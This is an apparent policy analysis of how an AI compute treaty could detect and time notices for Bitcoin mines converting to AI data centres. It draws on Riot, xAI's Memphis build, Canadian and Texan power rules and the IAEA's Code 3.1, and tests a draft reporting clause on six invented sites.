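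Riot has kept up its mining while making room for AI. It mined 1,637 bitcoin across all its sites in the third quarter of 2026, 16% more than a year earlier, according to 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the company's results. Riot has also leased out 910 MW at its other Texas campus, Corsicana, and will hand it over in three stages between September 2027 and July 2028, the report says. In January Riot put the approved power at its two campuses at 1.7 GW, which leaves about 1 GW for Corsicana. The tenant's computers and cooling would use nearly all of that, so any mix of mining and AI there should be temporary.

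The Energy Mag reports that IREN, another miner, has retired older mining machines so that its AI cloud business can use their wiring and building shells. IREN aims to deliver about 300 MW of computing capacity by the end of 2026. HIVE's plan for Boden might produce a third kind of mixed site, where mining continues on the power that the GPUs do not need.

Mining combines well with AI because the operator can interrupt it. A miner can run its machines on power that a tenant has leased but cannot use until its hall is ready. It can also earn money by pausing when the grid needs power. Riot does this for the Texas grid operator, and earned $31.1 million in credits in the first half of 2026 and another $24.7 million in the third quarter. These pauses matter to a treaty because they raise AI's share of a site's electricity use even when the AI computing has not changed.

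### Five measures that disagree

A site's AI share is the AI part divided by the whole site. Suppose a mine has a 500 MW connection and 400 MW of mining machines, which run 80% of the time. An AI company has leased 50 MW. So far the owner has finished one 5 MW hall, which holds about 3,570 H100s at 1.4 kW each and draws 60% of its maximum power on average.

| Measure | AI part | Whole site | AI share |
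|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted power | 50 MW | 500 MW | 10% |
| Power rating of installed equipment | 5 MW | 405 MW | 1.2% |
| Metered energy in a year | 26 GWh | 2,830 GWh | 0.9% |
| Floor area | 1,500 m² | 50,000 m² | 3% |
| Computing capacity | 3,570 H100-equivalents | 3,570 H100-equivalents | 100% |

The last row is 100% because mining ASICs count as zero, so AI's share of computing capacity at a Bitcoin mine would be 100% whether the site had one AI server or ten thousand.

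The first two rows differ just as widely at real sites. In August 2026, tenants had leased 34% of Rockdale's connection but were receiving only 3.6%. Measuring by revenue produces different shares again. Riot's data-centre business brought in $18.4 million of the company's $181.4 million revenue in the third quarter, or 10%. But $10.2 million of that was payment for fitting out the tenant's space, and rent alone was 4.5% of the company's revenue.

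Operators could also change the AI share by changing the denominator. To stay below a limit, an operator could buy old mining machines cheaply and plug them in, or count empty sheds in its floor area. It could also cross a limit unintentionally, without changing its AI hall. If the owner of the invented mine scrapped 360 MW of outdated machines, the AI share of installed power would rise from 1.2% to 11%, and a 10% rule would require a notice.

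### A small share of a large mine

Even with an agreed measure, a percentage threshold would exempt substantial AI computing at large sites and catch trivial amounts at small ones. One per cent of a 500 MW connection is 5 MW. Under the assumptions in Scher and colleagues' draft, that could power 3,570 H100s, which could complete a prohibited training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 3.3 days. One per cent of a 1 MW mine's supply is 10 kW, enough for seven H100s, which neither reference agreement would cover.

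| Site's connection | 1% of it | H100s at 1.4 kW each | H100-equivalents using Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 10 kW | 7 | 35 |
| 18 MW | 180 kW | 129 | 640 |
| 100 MW | 1 MW | 714 | 3,500 |
| 500 MW | 5 MW | 3,570 | 17,700 |

At Rockdale, the 5 MW that AMD received in January was 0.7% of the connection, so a 1% rule based on delivered power would have exempted it. Under a 10% rule, Riot would not have to file its first notice until December 2027. By then AMD should have had 50 MW for seven months, enough to run about 35,700 H100s.

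The obvious fix is to combine the percentage with a fixed amount. The rule could require the operator to report when the site passes either limit, or only when it passes both. The next table tests both versions with a limit of 10% of the site's connection and the fixed threshold of 2,000 H100-equivalents used in earlier examples of the high-threshold agreement.

| Site | 10% share | 2,000 H100-equivalents | Either limit | Both limits |
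|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW mine with 143 H100s (20% of the power) | Notice | No notice | Notice | No notice |
| 18 MW mine with 2,140 H100s (17%) | Notice | Notice | Notice | Notice |
| 500 MW mine with 3,570 H100s (1%) | No notice | Notice | Notice | No notice |
| 500 MW mine with 714 H100s (0.2%) | No notice | No notice | No notice | No notice |

Compared with the fixed threshold alone, the either-limit rule adds only the smallest site, which the high-threshold agreement is meant to leave alone. The both-limits rule leaves out the 500 MW mine with 3,570 H100s, which has the most AI computing in the table. Whatever figures the drafters choose, a percentage limit can only add sites below the fixed threshold or remove sites above it.

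The treaty can keep inspections proportionate without using a percentage, by confining inspectors' routine visits to the rooms that hold AI equipment. Supporters of a percentage could object that the owner of a giant smelter with a few AI servers in its control room may reasonably resent being treated as an AI company, but that complaint is about the burden of inspection, which this limit would reduce. A percentage may also be useful after the notice, when inspectors plan their work, because a mine that is 1% AI has many more places to hide servers than one that is 90% AI.

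The treaty should therefore disregard the size of the mine and apply the fixed thresholds for chips, halls and tenant agreements to the AI part alone.

### Which chips to add together

Even with a fixed threshold, the operator needs to know which chips to count together. Suppose a mine has two buildings leased to different tenants, and each building holds 1,200 H100s and is divided into four halls.

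| Unit of account | H100s counted together | Above 2,000? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 2,400 | Yes | Combines tenants who have nothing to do with each other |
| Building | 1,200 | No | An operator can put up another building |
| Hall | 300 | No | An operator can put up a partition |
| Electricity meter | 1,200 or 2,400 | Depends on the wiring | An operator can add a meter or generate its own power |
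| Cluster | 1,200 or 2,400 | Depends on the network | Only the tenants may know how the chips are linked |

Scher and colleagues count chips by cluster, which includes any chips that are physically co-located, but they do not specify in their draft whether two buildings on a large campus are co-located. This hardly matters for 1,200 H100s when the threshold is 16, but at a threshold of 2,000 the answer determines whether this operator has to report.

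The safest approach is to base the notice on the total number of chips at the site. An operator can count the chips brought onto its site without knowing how tenants have connected them, and laying a cable between the two buildings would not change the total. Some operators will have to report unrelated tenants who are each below the threshold, but the extra notices are a small burden. The cluster rule should also remain, so that the owner of two neighbouring sites cannot keep 1,200 linked H100s on each and report neither.

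The hall is a better unit for records. The declared baseline should list the chips and available power in each hall, because an inspector who knows only that a 700 MW campus has 18,000 H100s would have to search much of the campus to find them. Meters can provide evidence, but their number and position depend on the site's wiring, which makes them a poor basis for a legal duty.

The drafters should fix the site boundary in advance, as with the planning unit in English law. The boundary could enclose the area where one operator can cut the power and control entry. At Corsicana, the new lease covers 332 acres of connected land. If the tenant becomes the operator there, its land should become a separate site with its own baseline, and Riot's site should shrink accordingly.

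### Switching between mining and AI

An operator that switches between Bitcoin and AI needs separate machines for each. It could connect 10 MW of ASICs and 10 MW of AI servers to the same 10 MW supply and run whichever paid better. Switching might take minutes, and the utility's meter would show a steady 10 MW.

Averages are dangerous at such a site. Suppose the operator runs the AI servers for 30 days a year and mines for the other 335. AI then accounts for 8.2% of the annual energy, below a 10% limit. But 10 MW can supply about 7,140 H100s, and in 30 days they could perform:

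7,140 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is enough for 18 prohibited training runs.

A short averaging period would trigger too many notices. If the owner of the hypothetical 500 MW mine pauses mining on a hot afternoon to help the grid, the AI share of its electricity jumps from about 1% to 100% until mining resumes. An hourly test would require a notice for each such pause. A monthly average would smooth out most pauses but still miss a three-day training run.

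Counting installed and stored chips removes the need to choose a period. The operator reports the AI servers when they arrive and can then switch them on and off without another notice, because the site's capacity has not changed. GPUs that mine other currencies by day and run AI by night should also always count in full. This count does not measure how much the operator uses its chips, which inspectors can determine only by monitoring the chips or their network.

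The harder problem is an operator that removes its AI chips, leaves the register and brings the chips back the following season. Québec's electricity tariff for miners has a useful precedent. *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026), a filing by the state-owned utility Hydro-Québec, shows the current text beside proposed changes. Under the current text, a customer's minimum charge depends on its highest winter demand in the previous 12 months, so a miner cannot escape the charge by shutting down for a season. If the customer ends its contract and signs another for the same place and similar purposes within 12 months, Hydro-Québec treats the two contracts as one when calculating that minimum.

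An AI treaty could copy both ideas. A site would stay on the register for 12 months after its last AI chips left, or longer if it still had a hall that could restart within 90 days. If chips returned during that time, the operator would measure growth from the old baseline instead of from zero.

### The cost of keeping AI chips apart

In Article V, Scher and colleagues aim to keep AI chips and unrelated computers in different facilities, which would affect mixed sites most. The text exempts "ancillary" hardware, so a storage server that feeds data to the AI chips could stay, but a shed of mining ASICs could not.

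Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which barred both sides from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch facilities. Space rockets and missiles are hard to tell apart in satellite images, and so are cryptocurrency mines and AI halls. The comparison is weaker for on-site inspections, because an inspector inside the building can quickly distinguish a shelf of ASICs from a rack of GPUs.

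The cost of separation depends on what "facility" means. If it means the building, Riot may already comply wherever its tenants have their own buildings. If it means the campus, either the mine or the AI tenants would eventually have to leave. Rebuilding a 400 MW mine elsewhere would cost $120 million based on ZeusBTC's construction figures, and replacing even a 25 MW AI shell would cost $200 million to $350 million based on Cleary Gottlieb's. Neither estimate accounts for the wait for a new grid connection.

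Inspectors would gain something from full separation, because a working mine is a good place to hide AI servers. But moving the declared AI chips to another site would leave the mine and its sheds where they are, and the operator could still hide undeclared chips there. Since Scher and colleagues' draft requires only an aim, a workable compromise would be to separate the two activities within the site:

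- AI chips and mining machines occupy different halls, and the operator declares the boundary between them.
- Each AI hall has its own power feed and meter.
- Mining halls have only an ordinary internet connection and no fast data link to the AI halls.
- Inspectors may enter the mining halls as well as the AI halls.

The third condition would place almost no burden on a miner, because mining machines need so little bandwidth, and it would make AI servers hidden among the ASICs much less useful for a large training run. It would not stop an owner from running a finished model on single servers. The fourth condition would be the most contentious. Miners have trade secrets too, though counting the machines and looking at the cabling would reveal few of them.

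### How electricity law tells mining from AI

Electricity regulators already have to distinguish mining from other computing because some governments ration or price power differently for each. British Columbia has the closest existing equivalent to a change-of-use rule. The province's *Data Centre Facility and Hydrogen Production Facility Power Supply Regulation* (2026) defines an AI data centre as one, "other than a cryptocurrency mining project", in which at least 10% of the electricity supplied is or will be used for AI. The 10% includes electricity for related data storage and supporting equipment, such as cooling.

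For two years from February 2026, British Columbia's provincial utility, BC Hydro, may offer no more than 300 MW of new capacity for AI data centres and 100 MW for conventional ones, although any unused conventional capacity can go to AI. Companies that want 10 MW or more must compete for it, and no request may exceed 145 MW. BC Hydro's (2026) eligibility table covers new facilities, extra capacity and "any change in end use of electricity supply at an existing facility". *Data centre regulation in British Columbia* (2026), a summary by the law firm BLG, warns companies buying existing sites that a change in end use makes them subject to the limits too.

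Applicants found this hard to understand. In BC Hydro's *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026), one asked whether a buyer could use the power at an existing 50 MW site for a data centre, and complained that staff had earlier said this would never be allowed. BC Hydro replied that the buyer would have to enter the competition if the site was not already a data centre and the new load was at least 10 MW. The confusion may come partly from the legal texts. The regulation restricts new projects and "incremental capacity", meaning extra capacity that a customer requests, but the phrase about end use is in BC Hydro's own documents. A miner that converts 20 MW without asking for more power could argue that the regulation does not apply. A treaty should put the duty to report a change of use in its main text.

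Like any percentage threshold, the 10% test allows more AI computing at larger sites. A 145 MW data centre could devote just under 14.5 MW to AI, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and still count as "conventional". That may be acceptable in a law for allocating electricity, but it would not be in a treaty about AI.

The definition excludes a "cryptocurrency mining project", and the regulation does not specify how to classify a mine that adds an AI hall. If the whole site counts as a mining project, the hall is outside the AI category whatever its size. But when asked about a building shared by an AI data centre and a vertical farm, BC Hydro said that only the data centre would fall under the regulation and that the applicant would have to work out how much power each part used. Under that approach, a mine's AI hall would be a separate facility with an AI share close to 100%. The 10% test would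 then make no difference, and the 10 MW minimum would determine whether the hall was in the AI category.

British Columbia has also permanently banned new BC Hydro connections for mining, Global News reports, but existing mines can continue under their current agreements, according to The Deep Dive's *British Columbia Caps Power for AI Data Centers, Bans Crypto Mining*. In June 2025 the Norwegian government announced plans to temporarily ban new data centres that use the most power-hungry mining methods. Bans like these control who starts mining, so they give regulators no reason to have miners report when they stop.

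Québec's mining tariff, Rate CB, uses a fixed threshold. It applies when a customer uses electricity "in whole or in part" for mining and has at least 50 kW of equipment dedicated to it, about as much as 14 modern machines draw, regardless of the size of the rest of the site. An AI treaty could use the same structure for AI. Hydro-Québec also requires customers with mining projects of that size to get the provincial government's authorisation before they can join the tariff.

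The tariff does not specify what a miner must do when it switches to AI, and its prices could discourage miners from disclosing the change. A large miner currently pays 4.324 cents per kilowatt-hour for its authorised consumption and 18.767 cents for consumption "above or other than" that. If "other than" includes AI, which is unclear from the tariff, an operator running a 5 MW AI hall all year would save about C$6.3 million by passing it off as mining. In June 2026 Hydro-Québec proposed raising the higher price to 50 cents. Hydro-Québec's *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains* (2026) announced a wider plan that includes a separate rate for large data centres. Medicine Hat News (2026) reports that this rate would apply above 5 MW and that existing data centres would move to it over five years.

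Rate CB also gives operators a reason to separate the two uses. Hydro-Québec can order a miner to cut its demand to 5% of its recent peak, with two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. On a contract with a 20 MW peak, that leaves 1 MW. A 2 MW AI hall on the same contract would have to shed half its load or pay a penalty of about a dollar per kilowatt-hour, so an operator would probably want a separate contract for the hall. A mine's request for a separate contract would be a useful sign of conversion.

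A 2023 Texas law, Senate Bill 1929, requires a cryptocurrency mine on the state's main grid to register with the Public Utility Commission if its load exceeds 75 MW and it can interrupt at least a tenth of that load. A mine that handed all its power to AI tenants would no longer meet the definition, so it would no longer have to register, just when an AI treaty would need it to. A treaty body could still use such registers by asking states to report the name of any large mine that leaves one.

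### Checking the split

In its answer about the vertical farm, BC Hydro relies on the applicant to divide the power. A treaty body would want to check that division, and the usual tool is a submeter, which measures the power used by one part of a site behind the utility's main meter.

The submeter should be on the AI halls. If AI power were instead calculated by subtracting the mine's load from the site total, which may seem cheaper, small percentage errors in those large readings could be larger than the AI load itself. A main meter accurate to 0.2% can be off by 1 MW at a 500 MW site, enough to power 714 H100s, or Rubins equivalent to about 3,500 H100s.

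Checking the mine through its output is less precise still. A typical modern ASIC uses about 20 joules per trillion hashes, so a mine that performs 20 million trillion hashes per second should draw:

20 joules × 20 million per second = 400 MW

Mining results are easy to verify, but they show how much hashing took place, not how efficiently the machines did it. If the inspectors' estimate of efficiency is off by 5%, their estimate of the power used for mining is off by 20 MW, which could supply more than 14,000 H100s. Comparing that estimate with the site's total power use would expose a mine that had mostly stopped mining, but not one that had converted a single hall to AI.

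Direct submeters measure only the halls that the operator has declared, so someone hiding AI servers in a mining shed would connect them to the mining supply. Inspectors would need the site's wiring diagram to check which feeds serve which buildings, and would have to look inside the sheds. If one of fifty containers holds hidden servers, opening ten at random gives a 20% chance of finding them and opening twenty-five gives 50%. Under the high-threshold agreement, a cheat would have to fill several containers with H100s, which improves the inspectors' odds. Under the low-threshold agreement, two or three servers are enough to cheat, so inspectors would have to open every container or accept that they might miss a small cluster.

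## Set the deadlines and stop changes being split up

The rules for chips, halls and tenants define what an operator must report. The treaty must also set a deadline for each report and stop operators from avoiding a report by splitting a large change into small steps.

### The 122-day conversion in Memphis

The fastest well-documented conversion is xAI's Colossus, in a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis. The Daily Memphian's *Behind the Musk deal* describes a video call on 10 March 2024 in which Ted Townsend, head of the local chamber of commerce, pitched the city to Elon Musk. The public learned of the project on 5 June from the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024), before the Tennessee Valley Authority and other bodies had approved it. Officials at the city's utility had signed non-disclosure agreements, and council members learned of the project only the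 night before the announcement or on the day itself, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024).

Musk announced that the system had gone live on 22 July, on a network for up to 100,000 H100s, but Data Center Dynamics could not establish how many were running. According to Fortune (2024), Musk wrote on 2 September that the whole job had taken 122 days. NVIDIA (2024) gives the same total and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. If training began on 22 July, the first rack arrived on 3 July.

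None of these statements gives a start date. Counting back 122 days gives 3 May if the count ends at Musk's September post, or 22 March if it ends on 22 July. Either way, work had begun at least a month before the announcement.

The figure comes from two companies that benefit from a reputation for speed, and it describes a favourable case. The factory already had a cooling tower, air conditioning and heavy power feeds. xAI also started before its permanent power supply was ready by using gas turbines on trailers. By September 2024 the city's utility had approved only 50 of the 150 megawatts xAI wanted. The new substation went into service on 1 May 2025, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025).

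Most projects are slower than xAI's. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate that other companies' large clusters take about 15 months, while the first 200 MW at xAI's second Memphis site took six. At the converted bitcoin mines, Riot's large Texas leases allow 10 to 22 months before handover, and Keel's Moses Lake hall will get its first power more than a year after the plan became public.

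### Seven moments when the duty could begin

The table measures warning up to the start of AI computing or, for Riot's leases, up to handover.

| Moment | What inspectors can prove | What the owner can still undo | Warning in Memphis | Warning at slower projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Little, unless the owner shares board minutes | Everything | 80 to 134 days | Over a year (Moses Lake) |
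| Signed contract | Date, parties and usually power | Nearly everything, perhaps for a fee | Dates not public | 10 to 22 months (Riot) |
| Permit | Date and equipment, from public records | Most of the building work | None | Over a year (Panther Creek) |
| Start of works | Date, from photographs and contractors | The unfinished hall | 80 to 122 days | Up to 13 months (Moses Lake) |
| Chip order | Model and quantity, from the supplier | The order | Date not public | Unknown |
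| Delivery | Serial numbers and location | Chips can leave or go under seal | 19 days | Up to 3 months (Horinger) |
| Power-on | Power draw and heat | Nothing already computed | None | None |

A notice at power-on comes too late to prevent a prohibited training run. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, and the operator could copy the resulting model before an inspector arrived.

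Permits were less useful as evidence in Memphis than they might seem. The county health department told reporters that it regulated turbines like xAI's only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. xAI's *Why we chose Memphis* dates the permit for 15 turbines to July 2025, almost a year after training began. Passing generator applications to the treaty body would still help with ordinary projects, but it could miss an owner who rents temporary equipment to start quickly.

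A chip order shows how much computing a company wants, but it doesn't reliably show where the chips will go. Fortune reports that xAI received chips meant for Tesla, another of Musk's companies. A rule based on orders would have sent inspectors to the wrong company.

Contracts are the best early evidence because at least two parties hold a dated copy. xAI had seven contracts with the city's utility, covering electricity, water, gas and the use of a pipeline. The utility refused to give them to reporters because the request did not come from a Tennessee citizen. A treaty body would need a legal right to see such documents, and the treaty should say that non-disclosure agreements cannot prevent a notice.

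### What 180 days would have meant in Memphis

Several of the nuclear and chemical rules use a notice period of 180 days, which is longer than the whole Memphis project. The table uses 3 May as the start of work and shows when xAI would have had to file to keep its actual schedule. The last column assumes that xAI filed on the day of the call with Townsend, which is probably earlier than it could have.

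| 180 days before | Filing date needed to keep the schedule | Start of training after filing on 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| Start of work | 5 November 2023 | 25 November 2024 |
| First rack arrives | 5 January 2024 | 25 September 2024 |

Both dates in the middle column fall before the call. To start training on schedule, xAI would have had to name the factory at least two months before Townsend made the city's pitch. Otherwise, training would have started nine weeks late under the more lenient version and 18 weeks late under the stricter one.

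Some drafters would welcome that delay, since a treaty to slow AI development need not preserve record construction speeds. The rule would not delay most owners, because their projects take longer than 180 days anyway. But a long standstill gives the fastest builders a strong motive to describe early work as something else. Months of idle buildings would also be hard to justify under a treaty meant only to monitor AI computing.

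### Why the nuclear agency moved its deadline

The IAEA found that its earlier deadline for reporting new nuclear facilities was too late. Code 3.1, part of the Subsidiary Arrangements that set out the details of a safeguards agreement, sets the date by which a state must send design information. The 1976 version normally required it 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, so a state could build most of a plant before reporting it. Acton (2009) explains in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* that this left the IAEA too little time to prepare inspections.

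The IAEA's Board changed the rule in 1992. Under modified Code 3.1, a state must report a new facility as soon as it decides to build it or authorises construction, whichever is earlier. It then sends fuller information as the design develops.

Iran accepted the new version in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007 it announced a return to the old version, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. Acton calls this argument absurd, because parliament had not ratified the original arrangements either. The dispute became urgent in September 2009, when Iran reported another enrichment plant, near Qom. The United States said that construction had begun before March 2007. Acton thinks the date made no difference, because Iran could not leave the modified code without the IAEA's consent.

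Six months earlier, in the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), the adviser had agreed that Iran could not return to the old 180-day deadline on its own and was acting inconsistently with its Subsidiary Arrangements. But the adviser found it difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because the agreement required design information only "as early as possible" and the IAEA had for years accepted the 180-day deadline as satisfying those words.

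Iran had also used the later deadline to refuse inspectors access to a reactor under construction at Arak. The adviser rejected this reasoning because Code 3.1 governs when a state sends information, while the right to check that information continues throughout construction.

Iran applied the modified code again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped on 23 February 2021. In June 2026 it was still not applying the code, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran was the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that was not applying the code. The IAEA had received no early design information for the new reactors Iran had publicly announced. In a resolution of 10 June, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board stressed that the modified code was legally binding on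 Iran.

By then the dispute was part of a much larger one. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again in February 2026. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council over its wider safeguards failures. Security Council action is unlikely because Russia and China opposed the referral, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In a joint statement that month, the UK and its allies said that Iran was developing new facilities while still ignoring the code (UK government, 2026). In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while* (2026).

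A declaration alone can be of little use. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

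An AI treaty should therefore specify in its main text when the duty to notify begins, so that a state cannot dismiss the timing as an administrative detail. It should also give inspectors access from that day and require exact coordinates in the first notice.

### A deadline in two parts

The decision to convert a Bitcoin mine can be gradual, which makes it harder to date than a government's authorisation of a reactor. For an AI treaty, the duty to notify could begin when the operator formally approves a conversion or signs its first binding contract for one, whichever is earlier. The contract might be with a tenant, builder, utility or chip supplier. The operator would have to file within 14 days, or before work began if that was sooner.

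That rule gives early notice of slow projects but guarantees little notice of fast ones, so the treaty should add a minimum wait. AI chips could not arrive at an unregistered site until 60 days after the operator filed. To avoid a delay in Memphis, the operator would have had to file by 4 May 2024, which was the day after work began, according to the later estimate. Filing that day would have given inspectors 79 days before training began, compared with 33 under the 14-day transfer notice in Scher and colleagues' draft.

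Sixty days is a matter of judgement, and a tight deadline. The OPCW allows 90 days for the first visit to a chemical weapons plant awaiting conversion. A treaty body with few inspectors might also need 90 days, which could delay xAI by up to another month.

Inspectors need less notice for registered sites because they already know the layout and may have cameras there. The 14-day transfer notice could cover new chips in an existing hall, and a new hall could require 60 days' notice. Under the low-threshold agreement, 60 days would be too long for a small firm buying one server, so conversions below 1,000 H100-equivalents could also use the 14-day period.

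### Small additions that cross the limit together

An operator can evade a limit on single changes by splitting a large change into smaller ones. Suppose a company owns two registered sites joined by a fast data link, and the treaty requires notice of any increase above 1,000 H100-equivalents. Every eight months the company adds 450 to each site, so no single delivery reaches the limit. The table shows the running totals if the company never files a notice.

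| Month | 12-month total at each site | Growth over the baseline at each site | Growth over the baseline at both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| 9 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 17 | 900 | 1,350 | 2,700 |
| 25 | 900 | 1,800 | 3,600 |

A rolling 12-month period never triggers a notice, because at most two additions fall inside it. A fixed baseline triggers one for each site in month 17. Counting the linked sites together brings the notice forward to month 9. By month 25 the company has added enough computing to complete a prohibited training run in just over three days.

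An advantage of the rolling period is that a small operator needs to keep records for only a year. But registered operators would already keep an inventory for their 90-day updates, and the American rule for subsidised chip factories uses a ten-year total.

Those 90-day updates must not reset the baseline. If they did, an operator could add 999 H100-equivalents each quarter, nearly 4,000 a year, without giving advance notice. Only a notice that inspectors have had the chance to check should create a new baseline.

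A large planned expansion may also need its own notice. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports that xAI doubled Colossus to about 200,000 GPUs in roughly 92 days, little more than one reporting period. If the first notice had stated a maximum of 100,000 GPUs, the second phase would have needed a separate notice.

Deciding which sites to count together is harder than choosing the period. Suppose one owner has ten mines with 1,900 H100s each and no data links between them. Every site is below a threshold of 2,000, so a test based on data links would miss the combined 19,000. A test based on ownership would catch them, but it misses sites that belong to different shell companies and work as one cluster. The treaty should use both tests, and trace ownership to the ultimate parent company. The ownership test matters most for unregistered sites, since inspectors have no other record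 of them. At registered sites, adding together everything a large cloud company owns would mostly repeat its inventory updates.

An AI treaty could also cap the combined capacity of a state's unregistered sites, which would limit splitting between owners with no visible connection. The IAEA's 1968 safeguards system, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), has a similar cap for nuclear reactors. It exempts certain reactors below 3 MW of heat, but only while a state's reactors exempted this way total no more than 6 MW, so a state could exempt two 2.5 MW reactors but not a third. Under an AI treaty, the state would have to estimate the combined capacity of its unregistered sites from chip sales and transfers, so the cap would work only where those records were good.

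The same document lets the IAEA and a state agree to treat a complex of facilities as one unit when reporting changes in nuclear material. This approach would also suit neighbouring AI sites.

### Emergencies, cancellations and returns to mining

After a fire or flood, an operator may need new chips within days. The treaty could let it install replacements first and file within a week, if the Technical Body had cleared the shipment under a 48-hour procedure. The exemption should cover the capacity lost, not the number of chips lost. If a fire destroys 1,000 H100s and the supplier has only Rubins, about 113 Rubins would restore the lost capacity. Installing 1,000 would leave the site with 7,840 more H100-equivalents than it had before the fire.

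Many early notices will be for projects that never happen. Operators should be able to withdraw a notice without penalty, or they will put off filing until they are certain. The withdrawal should state what they have already built and where any ordered chips have gone. The standby rule would keep any finished hall on the register. For projects that are merely late, as Keel's were, the operator would only need to send a new date whenever the schedule slips by more than 90 days.

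An operator that returns to mining should report the serial numbers and destination of the departing AI chips. A hall filled with water-cooled ASICs keeps its capacity for AI computing, because the pipes and power supply still work. A site in Memphis went from its first rack to training in 19 days. The 12-month period on the register should therefore start only when inspectors confirm that the chips have gone, and the old baseline should remain in force until that period ends.

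### What a notice should contain

A notice needs enough detail for an inspector to find the site, estimate its future capacity and recognise a later change. The minimum is:

- the operator, landowner, tenant and chip owner, where known, with their ultimate parent companies;
- the site's coordinates and boundary, and a plan of its halls;
- the event that created the duty, its date and a document that proves it;
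- AI chips already on the site, by model and quantity, with stored chips listed separately;
- the maximum planned capacity, including any options a tenant holds;
- the power, cooling and backup supply available to each hall;
- fast data links to other sites, and other sites under the same ownership;
- expected dates for the start of work, completion, chip delivery and power-on;
- the destination of any AI chips leaving the site;
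- the name of a senior officer who certifies the information.

Operators will not know all of this when they sign a first contract. Modified Code 3.1 deals with the same problem by requiring more detail at each stage of design, and an AI treaty could use three stages. The first notice would identify the site, the parties and the maximum power. If the operator had not yet chosen its chips, the Technical Body would estimate capacity from the most efficient model on sale. The operator would report the chips' model and quantity before they shipped, and their serial numbers within 14 days of installation. Once inspectors had checked the final list, it would become the declared baseline.

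## Try a draft clause on six sites

Rules that work separately can clash when one operator has to follow all of them. The clause below combines the triggers for chips, halls and tenants with the deadlines. It is invented, and no state or published draft has proposed it. It requires advance notice for listed changes and a report every 90 days for the rest.

### The clause and its numbers

1. An operator shall give its national authority advance notice if:
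   - (a) AI chips will take an unregistered site above the site threshold;
   - (b) AI chips will take a registered site above its declared baseline by more than the growth allowance;
   - (c) a hall will be able to supply at least the power limit to computers other than listed mining ASICs, and will have two of these features or could have them within 90 days: liquid cooling, a fast internal network, and backup power for the computers;
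   - (d) an agreement will give a tenant, for such computers, at least the power limit more than the operator last declared for that tenant.
2. The operator shall file within 14 days of approving the change or signing the first binding contract for it, and before work starts. AI chips shall not arrive until 60 days after filing. The wait is 14 days if they are going into a registered hall, or if the site will have less than 1,000 H100-equivalents.
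3. Every 90 days, the operator of a registered site shall report all other changes to its chips, halls, tenants and owners. Replacing a failed chip with one of the same model always belongs in this report.
4. The total includes every AI chip on the site, installed or stored, at its highest score. Listed mining ASICs score zero. Linked sites count as one, and so do unregistered sites with the same ultimate owner. A 90-day report does not change the baseline.

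The low-threshold and high-threshold versions use the same words with different numbers.

| Number | Low-threshold version | High-threshold version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site threshold | 16 H100-equivalents | 2,000 H100-equivalents | 16 is from Scher and colleagues' draft; 2,000 is a placeholder |
| Growth allowance | 16 H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100-equivalents | Placeholders |
| Power limit | 500 kW | 500 kW | Roughly the power that 2,000 H100-equivalents of Rubins need |
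| Wait before chips arrive | 60 or 14 days | 60 or 14 days | 14 is from the same draft; 60 is a placeholder |
| Time to complete a hall's features | 90 days | 90 days | Placeholder |

The borrowed numbers are uncertain, since Scher and colleagues describe many of their own figures as guesses that need further study. Koopmanschap and Barten list a proposal by Miotti and colleagues to regulate clusters from 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100s at 16-bit speed, and one by Aguirre that would start at 10¹⁸, or about 1,000 H100s. The 2,000 used here is more lenient than either, although it fits an agreement limited to thousands of chips.

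### Six invented sites

Suppose both versions are in force throughout 2027. The two AI halls are already on the register, and the other four sites are not.

| Site | Change in 2027 | Trigger | Notice due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 MW mine with 11,400 ASICs | Orders 11,000 newer ASICs on 1 March | None | None | Right |
| 30 MW mine with 8,500 ASICs | Approves water cooling for a 10 MW building on 3 May | None | None | Right |
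| 50 MW mine with ten buildings | Orders 1,600 H100s for one building on 11 January | Low: 1(a). High: none | Low: 25 January. High: none | Right in both |
| 4.2 MW AI hall with 3,000 H100s | Orders 1,680 Rubins to replace them on 1 February | 1(b) | 15 February | Right |
| 10 MW AI hall with 7,000 H100s | Signs a new tenant for the same chips on 1 June | 1(d) | 15 June | False alarm |
| 12 MW factory shell with no chips | Approves liquid cooling and backup power on 1 March; work starts on 1 April | 1(c) | 15 March | Right |

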